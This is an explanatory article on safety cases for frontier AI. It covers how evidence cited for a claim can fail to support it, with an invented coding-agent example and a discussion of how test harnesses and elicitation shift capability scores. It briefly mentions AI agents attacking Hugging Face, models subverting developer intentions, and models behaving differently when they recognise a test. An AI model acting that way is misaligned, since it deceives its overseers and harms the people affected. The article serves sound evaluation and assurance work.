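# Evidence that does not support the claim it is cited for in safety cases

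## Safety cases: claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and military equipment, and since about 2024 the companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to make similar arguments for the safety of their products. Much of the evidence is test results and analyses. A developer can collect this evidence carefully and report it honestly, yet cite it for a claim it has no bearing on. Reviewers easily miss this fault, a relevance gap, because each piece of evidence holds up when checked on its own.

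Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, showing that a plant was safe had traditionally meant showing that it followed the design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this approach gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). Under a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until its developer gives a convincing argument that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think it effective. Critics reply that it can give false assurance, since an adequate safety case is very hard to write and review.

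Buhl and colleagues say a safety case needs four parts: an objective that the system has to meet, arguments that it meets the objective, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. Test results or a list of good practices that the developer followed are not enough on their own. In their example, the objective is that an imaginary AI model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The scope covers who can use the model (anyone with a free online account) and the safeguards around it (including an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff). It also contains an expiry condition. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tooling and for some further training, and the developer has to write a new case once the model has gained more than that.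 Evidence from outside the scope needs some further reason to count as relevant.

### Who writes, reviews and relies on a safety case

The developer writes the safety case, usually before a decision such as whether to release a model. Someone else, ideally an independent outsider, reviews it before it goes to the people who make the decision, such as a board of directors or a regulator. Sometimes the regulator both reviews the safety case and makes the decision. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also includes auditors among the readers, who use the document to hold a developer to account across successive versions of a product.

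*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) presents a rigorous method for writing and judging safety cases. It describes the reviewer as someone who reads the developer's case and decides whether to accept it, perhaps after commissioning some independent analysis. Because reviewers do not repeat the developer's work, they depend on the developer to record exactly which system a test ran on, and how.

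How much outsiders can find out varies considerably. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions on whether a model's protections are sufficient, and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. In November 2026 the company also announced agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company's description of this work as "complementing our safety cases". Apollo will review four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

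Critics found the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Such access helps assessors judge whether test evidence is relevant to the released system, because a small change made between the test and the release may not appear in the formal documents, and they would then need to ask the engineer who made it.

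### How the parts fit together

Lee and colleagues define a claim as a true or false statement about a property of a particular object, such as "the model cannot do this harmful thing". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. In a case of realistic size, the claims form layers. The developer breaks the top claim, that the system is safe enough, into subclaims that together imply it, then breaks those down further until they are simple enough for evidence to establish.

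Bloomfield and Rushby want every step of the argument to include a written justification of why the claim follows from what supports it. They also want each step to be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. Suppose a developer splits "the system is safe" into one subclaim for each hazard. The conclusion follows only if the list of hazards is complete and the developer has considered the hazards both individually and in combination. Completeness therefore becomes a separate claim, a "side-claim", which the developer must support or openly declare as an assumption. If the subclaims only make the conclusion likely, Bloomfield and Rushby hold that the reasoning is faulty or a subclaim is missing. Lee and colleagues doubt that AI developers can meet such a strict standard. Nobody designs a large model line by line to a specification, and developers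 discover much of what it can do only after training, so arguments about it rely more on statistics and comparison with existing systems.

The strict view supplies two useful tests. In Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme, an argument is valid if everything in it connects, with one claim at the top and evidence or stated assumptions at the bottom. Software can check this, though the check becomes more complicated once reviewers have attached doubts to the diagram. An argument is sound if it is valid and its steps and evidence also hold for the actual system, which takes human judgement to decide. An argument with a relevance gap can be valid but not sound. The gap tends to occur near the bottom, where the developer moves from a measured claim, which the evidence establishes directly, to the useful claim that the case needs.

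Developers commonly draw these arguments in one of two notations. Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) has separate types of node for claims, arguments and evidence, with lines that run from a claim down to its argument and from there to subclaims or evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has much the same content under other names. A claim is a "goal", the step that breaks it into smaller goals is a "strategy", and an item of evidence is a "solution". GSN also has context nodes, in which the developer can record the system and setting that a goal refers to.

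Authors can reason badly even when they use a diagram. Feakins and colleagues criticise a CAE template for the risk of AI-assisted hacking in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. They say this misses the point of the notation. Omitting the argument also makes it easier to cite irrelevant evidence, since the argument step is where an author would have to explain why the tests bear on the claim.

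### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

Frontier AI developers came to this kind of argument through their own risk policies. A safety framework is a company's general plan for assessing and limiting the dangers of its models. In it, the company typically names some dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that crosses one. When Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024, sixteen companies had committed to publishing such a framework and four had done so. A company that tests a model, finds it below every threshold and releases it has relied on an argument, whether or not anyone wrote it down. That argument depends on an inability claim, which is that the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing in question. The test results usually appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities,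 safety tests and safeguards.

Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases partly to make such unstated arguments explicit. A developer would have to show both that it had followed its framework and why doing so keeps the risk acceptable. The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and has since produced sketches and templates. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both included safety cases in their frameworks. Under the third version of its policy, Anthropic also issues Risk Reports every three to six months. These include threat models, evidence, mitigations, risk analyses and reviews of past decisions, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

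OpenAI began using the term prominently in the autumn of 2026, after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover training but not the use of the finished model, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

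The definition that Buhl and colleagues use excludes system cards, which collect information relevant to a decision. A system card would become a safety case only if the developer added an argument that the information gives enough assurance for a stated use. A Risk Report comes closer because it covers threats and mitigations together. But it describes overall risk at one company, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting, so a report qualifies only to the extent that it makes that narrower argument. The Institute's sketches have the right form but are intentionally provisional. In its September wording, OpenAI effectively admitted that this kind of documentation did not yet meet the standard.

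Feakins and colleagues would set a stricter standard, which even the published templates for AI do not meet. In older industries, a safety case begins with a system's design and continues until its retirement, while AI developers and the researchers who advise them have mostly written about the moment of release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that not crashing in testing is only one part of the argument for its safety.

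Whether a document is labelled a safety case matters less for the study of relevance gaps than it may seem. Someone who reads a system card and concludes that the model is safe to use has supplied the missing argument privately, so no reviewer can inspect it. Irrelevant evidence does at least as much damage in a system card as in a formal safety case.

### An invented example: the coding agent

The following example is invented. A company sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software on a customer's computer. Version 2.1 ships with shell access, which means that it can give commands to the operating system much as the customer could. The company claims that version 2.1 does not delete files outside its project folder, and it cites two results. The agent passed 500 test tasks, which the company ran on version 2.0 without shell access, and it earned a good score on a benchmark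 of refusing harmful requests. Laid out in the manner of CAE, the argument might run like this:

- Claim: Version 2.1, with shell access, does not delete files outside its project folder.
  - Argument: Such a deletion could happen by the agent's own mistake or at a user's request, so it is enough to rule out both.
    - Claim: The agent does not delete these files by mistake.
      - Evidence: 500 passed test tasks, run on version 2.0 without shell access.
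    - Claim: The agent does not delete these files on request.
      - Evidence: A good score on a benchmark of refusing harmful requests.

The argument is well structured, with a single claim at the top, every part connected, and evidence at the end of each branch. The argument step may be incomplete, since an agent could also delete a file because of an instruction hidden in something it reads, and neither branch would cover that. That would be a gap in the list of hazards, which is a different fault from citing evidence that does not support the claim. Even if the list is complete, the company ran all 500 tasks properly, no file outside the folder went missing, and the benchmark score is correct, the top claim still has no support, for three separate reasons.

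One is the configuration, meaning everything that runs together with the model, including its tools and permissions. Suppose that without a shell the agent could change files only through an editing tool that rejected any location outside the project folder. The agent would then have passed on this point in all 500 tasks, however careless it was. With a shell, it can run a clean-up command on the wrong location and erase a folder of family photographs, a mistake that was impossible in the tests.

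The test results also come from version 2.0 of the model, not version 2.1. Between the two, the company may have retrained the model to finish long jobs with fewer questions to the user, so version 2.1 might remove old files where version 2.0 would have stopped to ask. The results describe version 2.0 accurately, but applying them to version 2.1 requires the premise that the two behave alike in this respect, and nothing in the case supports that premise. Many companies that build on AI models are in a worse position than this one because, as Lee and colleagues observe, the supplier of the underlying model may update it without notice.

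The benchmark has a different defect, which is that it measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. An agent that wipes the wrong folder during an ordinary job has received no harmful request to refuse. The score gives little support even on the second branch. "Clear some space on my disk" is a harmless request, and an agent that refuses every request for malware may still carry it out in the wrong place. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that Anthropic raised a broader concern about its own industry's tests in a November 2026 paper, arguing that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

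The company's claim may still be true. Version 2.1 may never delete a stray file, but that would be luck, because the company's evidence did not establish it. The three gaps are also independent of one another. If the company reran the 500 tasks on version 2.1 with the shell still switched off, the result would apply to the current version but not to the product as sold, which has the shell switched on.

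## What it takes for evidence to support a claim

In the coding-agent example, the results on the company's test tasks support its conclusion only if we assume that versions 2.0 and 2.1 treat files the same way and that a shell makes no difference. An assumption that connects a measured claim to a useful claim in this way is called a linking premise. A relevance gap exists when the evidence is genuine, so the measured claim is true, but the linking premise is missing or false.

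A premise is missing if the developer neither states it nor gives a reason to believe it. It may still be true, in which case the developer can keep the original results and add an explanation or a small extra experiment. If it is false, the developer needs different evidence or a more modest claim. A reviewer often cannot tell at first whether the premise is true, because the developer has given her nothing to check.

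### Neighbouring faults

A safety case can fail in other ways that are easy to confuse with a relevance gap. The coding agent's case could suffer from any of these:

| Fault | How it might arise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or fabricated evidence | The company invented some results, or its script looked for missing files on the wrong disk | Run the test properly |
| Thin evidence | The company ran only five tasks, on version 2.1 with its shell | Run more tasks |
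| False claim | Version 2.1 does delete files outside its folder | Change the agent or withdraw the claim |
| Relevance gap | The company ran all 500 tasks properly, on version 2.0 without a shell | Test the product as sold, or show that the differences do not matter |

An audit of the test will expose faulty evidence by showing that the measured claim is false or unproven, but it will not expose a relevance gap between that claim and the one the evidence is cited for.

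Weak evidence can be hard to distinguish from irrelevant evidence, because it too can leave a reviewer's confidence in a claim almost unchanged. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a benchmark of 520 prompts that draws no harmful answer from a model. This result is 0.77 times as probable if the model answers harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 as it is if the rate is one in 2,000, so it does little to show which rate is correct. If the two possible rates are instead one in 100 and one in 200, the same result is about 14 times as probable at the lower rate. The result is relevant in both cases, and a large enough benchmark would compensate for the rarity of the harm, whereas repeating a test that safe and unsafe systems pass equally often would add no support.

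When a claim is false, the fault is in the system. This can happen even when the evidence is strong and relevant, because a good test will occasionally clear an unsafe product. Even a perfect linking premise would not make the claim about the agent certain. Five hundred passes on the right version, with the shell switched on, would still not prove that the agent never deletes a stray file, but the remaining doubt would be about the amount of evidence.

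### Warrants and the two claims

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave the classic account of such premises in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). He distinguished between the data a speaker starts with, the claim she reaches, and the warrant, which is the rule that lets her move from the data to the claim. In his example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably Harry is a British subject. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Toulmin also allowed for exceptions, such as Harry having since become an American. A listener can therefore accept that Harry was born in Bermuda and still reject the conclusion.

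A linking premise is the warrant for one step in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, treat side-claims as conditions on a step's warrant and observe that much of the doubt left in a case tends to lie there. Assurance 2.0 is their method for safety cases and similar arguments about security and other critical properties.

In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) require the developer to present evidence in two steps. The developer states what the evidence is in the measured claim and what it means in the useful claim, and connects the two with a written justification. Their standard example comes from software testing. Engineers derive tests from a program's requirements, run them, and record how thoroughly the tests exercised the program's internal logic. The measured claim is that the tests reached a specified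 level of coverage. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, such as old, disabled debugging routines, which are hazardous because a fault might reactivate them.

A theory of testing justifies the step from measured coverage to the useful claim if a side-claim holds, namely that the engineers measured coverage on the executable code that the machine runs. If they measured it on the source code instead, the useful claim lacks support, even if their records are accurate.

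Separating the measured claim from the useful claim can also show what a set of data does support. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians in New York where to add armour to its planes. Bloomfield and Rushby give the figures for damaged planes that had returned: 1.11 bullet holes per square foot on the engine, 1.55 on the fuel system, 1.73 on the fuselage and 1.8 on the rest of the plane. The measured claim was about damage, but the useful claim was about survival. Using the figures to justify armouring the fuselage, which had the most holes of the named parts, would have meant assuming that the lost planes had been hit in the same places. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that this was probably false. Planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, so the armour belonged where the returning planes had few holes. The data therefore gave good support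 to armouring the engine and none to armouring the fuselage.

Writing two claims helps only if the developer words the measured claim narrowly. If the company had written "the agent passed 500 file-safety tasks", without mentioning the version or the missing shell, it would have technically followed the rule while hiding both gaps.

### What a defeater attacks

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt some part of a case. Reviewers of the coding agent might raise any of the following:

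- Against the claim: last week version 2.1 deleted a customer's photographs.
- Against the evidence: the script that looked for missing files never checked the second disk.
- Against the step: the agent had no shell during the tests.

A relevance gap creates a defeater against the step from evidence to claim. The reviewer who points out the missing shell is objecting that the results would look much the same whether or not version 2.1 deletes anything. She can raise this objection while accepting every result in the company's files, and she doesn't need to believe that version 2.1 deletes anything.

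Philosophers draw a related distinction between rebutting defeaters, which offer evidence that a claim is false, and undercutting defeaters, which show that the support for it is inadequate. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) uses "undercutting" both for too little testing and for evidence with a gap. This is logically reasonable, since the evidence does not justify the claim in either case. But the word is too broad for a reviewer to use, because a developer told only that the support is inadequate may run the same irrelevant test again.

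In Bloomfield and Rushby's later scheme, a reviewer can attach a defeater to any part of the diagram. The claim it affects and every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim, immediately count as unsupported. The developer then has to refute the defeater, revise the case, or justify accepting the doubt as negligible. If the defeater proves correct, the affected claim normally remains unsupported, and it counts as false only if the defeater is its exact negation. This suits relevance gaps, because showing that the tests lacked a shell does not show that the agent deletes files.

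### Measuring support

Bloomfield and Rushby draw on confirmation theory, the study of how far evidence supports a hypothesis, to judge how much weight an item of evidence carries. Let C be the useful claim and E the evidence. P(C), the reviewer's prior, is her probability for the claim before she sees the evidence, and P(C|E) is her probability afterwards. P(E|C) is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|not C) is the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

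P(C|E) looks like the natural measure of support, but it combines what the evidence contributed with what the reviewer already believed. Two older measures separate them. One comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, the other from the statistician I. J. Good, who developed it with Alan Turing in wartime codebreaking:

- Keynes: log [P(C|E) / P(C)]
- Good: log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]

Both measures equal zero when the evidence is irrelevant to the claim and are negative when it counts against the claim. The fraction inside Good's measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

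To apply them to the coding agent, suppose that the company has run its tasks on version 2.1, so that only the shell is in question. The numbers here are invented. A reviewer starts with a probability of 0.70 that the agent is safe, meaning that it leaves files outside the folder alone. A safe agent passes all the tasks 95% of the time and otherwise fails for some unrelated reason. With the shell switched on, an unsafe agent passes only 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 such agents, 700 would be safe, and 665 of those would pass. Of the 300 unsafe agents, 30 would pass. So 665 of the 695 agents that pass are safe, and a pass raises the reviewer's probability that the agent is safe to about 0.96.

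Without the shell, the agent can't change anything outside the folder because the editing tool blocks it, so an unsafe agent can show its carelessness only indirectly, for instance by wrecking files inside the folder that the user wanted to keep. Suppose an unsafe agent passes 80% of the time. Then 240 unsafe agents pass along with the 665 safe ones, and belief that the agent is safe rises only to about 0.73. If the company counted a run as a failure only when a file outside the folder disappeared, every agent would pass, and that belief would stay at 0.70.

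| Test | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards | Keynes (base 10) | Good (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With shell | 9.5 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Without shell | 1.19 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Without shell, counting only outside deletions | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose a second reviewer trusts the company and starts at 0.95. The test without a shell raises her probability to about 0.96, which is where the first reviewer ended up after the much better test. Someone who saw only the final figure could not tell which test had produced it, so a high P(C|E) alone does not show how strongly the evidence supports the claim.

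Strong evidence for a claim can still leave the claim improbable. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a disease that 1% of people have and a test that detects every case but also flags 10% of healthy people. A positive result is strong evidence of disease because it multiplies the odds by ten, but the patient's probability of having the disease is still only about 9%.

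The two measures can rank evidence differently. Keynes's measure has a ceiling that depends on the prior, and a reviewer who starts at 0.95 cannot become much more confident. For her, the test with the shell scores 0.020 on this measure, slightly less than the 0.021 that the test without a shell scores for the reviewer who starts at 0.70. Good's measure is the same for both reviewers and is much higher for the test with the shell. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the measures can disagree but expect them to agree when support is strong, which this example suggests is too optimistic. Good's measure seems better for finding relevance gaps, because the reviewer has to ask how often an unsafe system would have produced the same result.

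Kaur makes the equivalent point about red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to provoke harmful behaviour. Testers often report how frequently an attack succeeds. Suppose an attack breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail on a safe model as on an unsafe one, so its failure is evidence that a model is safe. If the attack instead breaks 90% of both, its failure is no evidence of safety, even though its success rate against unsafe models is the same.

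Evidence that seems strong can look weaker once someone considers how the claim could be false. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a developer who needs to show that a test oracle, the means of deciding whether a test's output is correct, is itself sound. The developer has validated the oracle extensively on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. Bloomfield and Rushby give the validation a weight of zero because it does not show how the oracle handles the changed requirements. This is perhaps too severe, because the validation would still have exposed an oracle that misjudged the unchanged requirements. It would be fairer to split the claim in two and give the validation zero weight only for the part about the changes.

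Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that evidence for a compound claim has to support every part of it. In their example, someone draws a card and reports that it is an ace. The probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4, but the probability that it is red stays at one half, even though the ace of hearts is red. Without this requirement, a company could claim that its agent "refuses harmful requests and leaves outside files alone" and support the combined claim with a good refusal score, which has nothing to do with files.

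### The dispute over numerical confidence

A reviewer has to estimate these percentages subjectively, because she doesn't have a thousand coding agents from which to calculate them. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report by Graydon and Holloway (2016; journal version in *Safety Science*, 2017), describes an experiment by Cyra and Górski that provides some evidence on how consistent such judgements are. In the experiment, 31 master's students judged how strongly a set of premises supported a conclusion. When the same student judged the same step again, the answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 of a category on a five-point scale.

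Graydon and Holloway mainly criticized methods that combine confidence in individual items of evidence into a confidence figure for the whole case. They examined twelve such methods and got implausible results from nine by varying the inventors' own examples. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was not suited to being varied in this way.

In one of their variants, a system had 21 hazards. When they replaced good evidence about one hazard with damning evidence, the score for overall safety fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. They then relabelled nineteen of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about it, and the score fell to 0.079.

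Some of the failures concern relevance directly. In another method, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered the calculated confidence in safety only from about 90% to 86%. Yet dealing with the listed hazards shows that the system is safe only if the list is complete. A further method treated the suitability of the context as one weighted factor among several, so analysts using it might accept a claim based on evidence from an entirely different system. Three methods had analysts rate evidence without reference to the claim it was meant to support. Graydon and Holloway object that evidence has strength only in relation to a particular claim. They also found no trustworthy source for the numbers that analysts would have to enter, and concluded that nobody should rely on these methods to decide which critical systems to deploy until research shows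 that the results can be trusted.

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures arise because the methods do not judge soundness separately from strength. In Assurance 2.0, people judge soundness first, so a reviewer who almost wholly distrusted the list of hazards would reject the case before anyone calculated anything. If someone did go on to calculate, Bloomfield and Rushby's formula multiplies confidence in the handling of the hazards by confidence that the list is complete. With 90% confidence in the handling, 85% confidence in completeness gives 76.5% overall, and near-zero confidence in completeness gives a result near zero.

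This deals with the counterexample about completeness, but it also concedes that people have to find any relevance gap before the calculation begins, because the calculation will not find it. Bloomfield and Rushby also answer with reasoning and worked examples, not the evidence Graydon and Holloway demanded that the numbers are trustworthy. They acknowledge that few participants in studies of such methods showed much enthusiasm for numbers. They have also stopped recommending two of their own earlier formulas for general use, because these gave very low confidence in the top claim and the results hardly depended on the structure of the argument.

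The one-test calculation is much narrower than the methods that Graydon and Holloway criticised, because it concerns one item of evidence and one claim and does not combine anything across the case. Its inputs are still guesses, but the test with the shell raises belief more than the test without it across a wide range of guesses. Suppose reviewers put an unsafe agent's chance of passing anywhere from 5% to 20% with the shell, and from 70% to 90% without it. Starting from 0.70, belief ends up between 0.92 and 0.98 with the shell and between 0.71 and 0.76 without it. A sceptic who starts at 0.50 and keeps the original pass rates ends up at 0.90 with the shell and 0.54 without it.

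Reviewers can often leave the numbers out. Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend numerical values in most cases and think that grades such as small, medium and large can be enough. The outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case used five verbal grades in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). With or without numbers, the method depends on knowing how the test was set up. A reviewer who does not know that the shell was off will put the unsafe agent's chance of passing at 10% when it was 80%, and she will get 0.96 even if her arithmetic is correct.

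## Tests run on a different configuration

An AI model needs other software to send it text and act on its output. A test result therefore describes the model together with that software, its settings and the people who used it. The coding agent's missing shell is one of many ways a tested configuration can differ from the one in use.

### The parts of a configuration

Much of the software around the model is part of the harness, the program that passes information to the model, carries out the model's actions and determines how much of the earlier conversation the model receives. Developers change the harness and the other parts of the configuration for ordinary reasons such as cost, speed and security.

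| Part | How the test might differ from the product | A conclusion this could undermine |
|---|---|---|
| Model variant | Testers use a variant without safety training | The released model refuses dangerous requests |
| Prompt | Only the product has an instruction to finish jobs without asking questions | The agent asks before it deletes anything |
| Tools and permissions | The test has no shell or internet access | The agent cannot damage other files |
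| Memory | The test harness discards the model's reasoning after every step | The model cannot carry out a long plan |
| Attempts | Testers allow one attempt, but users can make fifty | The model cannot write a working attack program |
| Safeguards | A filter runs in the company's own app but not for business customers | Attempts at misuse fail |
| People | The testers have an afternoon, but attackers have months | Nobody can get past the filter |

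The configuration of a physical product can also affect its test results. In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. The tower's outer panels had a plastic core between two thin sheets of aluminium. Builders could rivet such panels flat to a frame or, as at Grenfell, fold them into hollow "cassettes" and hang them on rails. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* says that a French testing house put the riveted panels in fire class C and the cassettes in class E, on a scale that runs from A1 down to F. Anyone who relied on a fire certificate for riveted panels would have been misled about the tower, even though the certificate accurately described the same material.

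### Which differences matter for which claim

Many differences between test and use are harmless. Whether a particular one breaks the link depends on what the developer is claiming.

Suppose a safety case makes an inability claim, such as that a model cannot write working attack programs, and the company counts this as true if the model scores below a threshold T on a set of hard hacking tasks. Let C(test) be the model's score in the tested set-up, and C(use) the highest score it could reach in any set-up the safety case covers. The test establishes that C(test) < T, but the safety case requires C(use) < T. The second follows from the first if C(use) ≤ C(test), meaning the tested set-up was at least as capable as any the safety case covers. The company can therefore remove the model's safety training, add tools and allow a hundred attempts in the test without weakening the claim. If the tested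 set-up was less capable, the company has to show that the difference could add no more than some amount d to the score, and C(test) has to be below T by more than d.

C(use) covers whatever customers can build. If the company sells access to the model for use in other software, the relevant comparison is with the best harness a determined customer could write, which may be much stronger than the company's own app.

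Weak testing undermines reassuring results much more than alarming ones. A model that fails at a task in a poor set-up may well succeed in a better one, but if it succeeds even in the poor set-up, it has shown that it can do the task.

A test run without filters may be ideal for an inability claim, but it cannot support a company's claim that its filters stop people from misusing a model. For that, the company has to test the safeguards as it ships them, on every route by which customers reach the model. Its testers must at least match the attackers it expects in skill, time, number of attempts and knowledge of the defences. Giving testers an advantage, for example by telling them how the filter works, does not weaken the evidence. A week of failed attacks by the company's staff would not show that the filter can withstand a group that works on it for a year and shares what it learns.

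Claims about how a system tends to behave are harder to support, because often nobody knows which set-up is the worst case. Giving the coding agent a shell clearly adds ways for it to do damage. The effect of more reasoning is much less clear, since the agent might use it to double-check a folder's location or to find a way around a permission error. Asking the user to confirm each deletion might prevent accidents, or the user might start clicking "yes" out of habit. Without a known worst case, the developer can't test that case and infer that the product is at least as safe, and has to match the test to the product or test a range of set-ups that covers the likely uses. Even when the software matches, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

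### How much the set-up can change a score

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full capability through tools, prompting and repeated attempts. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, measured its effect on CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests from Meta. In one group of tests, the model received the source code of a small program and had to find an input that would exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw in which input that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory. Meta had required the model to reply with only the answer, without writing out any reasoning or running the program. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1, and Meta concluded from the test results that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

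When Glazunov and Brand repeated the test with Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 with one attempt and 0.20 with twenty. When they let it reason at length, browse the code, run scripts and examine the program in a debugger, its score rose to 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. More attempts could not have replaced the tools, because the models had earned only partial marks with Meta's prompt, for inputs that happened to be about the right length. Glazunov and Brand expected such scores to level off at around 0.50.

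The gains varied greatly between models. With twenty attempts, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with the tools. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 0.26 with the tools at first, but as much as 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added a sentence to the prompt telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

In Meta's set-up, a model would have scored close to zero whether or not it could exploit these flaws, so a low score was hardly evidence of inability. Meta's wider conclusion may still have been right. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought AI tools needed substantial progress before they would make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work.

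Counting repeated attempts can also change a result considerably. RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks that take a human expert several hours each, on which a score of 1 matches a good human solution. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Google's updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives 0.73, which Google calculated with the method of METR, the research organisation behind the benchmark. The card's text still puts the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance, and cites its "poor median performance" to argue that it probably could not speed up AI research substantially.

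The median attempt is the right measure if a user gets one try and cannot check the result, but in much of AI research a user can run the model many times, measure which program is fastest and keep that one. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed after one success in ten, because it expected someone could easily improve such a model's success rate. The higher RE-Bench score removes much of the support that the low score appeared to give Google's conclusion. It does not prove the conclusion wrong, because the benchmark covers only some of the skills that AI research requires.

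Scores can differ more between testers than between models. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, whereas METR had scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. AI Lab Watch attributes the gap to Anthropic's weaker elicitation. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so part of the gap may come from how each organisation calculated them.

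A much newer model has shown an effect of similar size. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize, is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. It does not test safety, but it shows unusually clearly how much a harness can affect a score. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day for the same model. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model chooses what to record in visible notes and carries only those notes forward. The 99.9% came from its Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed.

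These are the best scores in each harness, and Astra achieved them at different settings for reasoning effort. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same reasoning effort, changing the harness added between 36 and more than 80 percentage points. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the other, so measuring each change separately would not have predicted their combined effect. Even in the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Glazunov and Brand found a similar result in a corrected version of Meta's memory corruption tests, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a single attempt fell from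 0.22 to 0.19 with the extra tools. So a tester can't assume that the set-up with the most features is the most capable.

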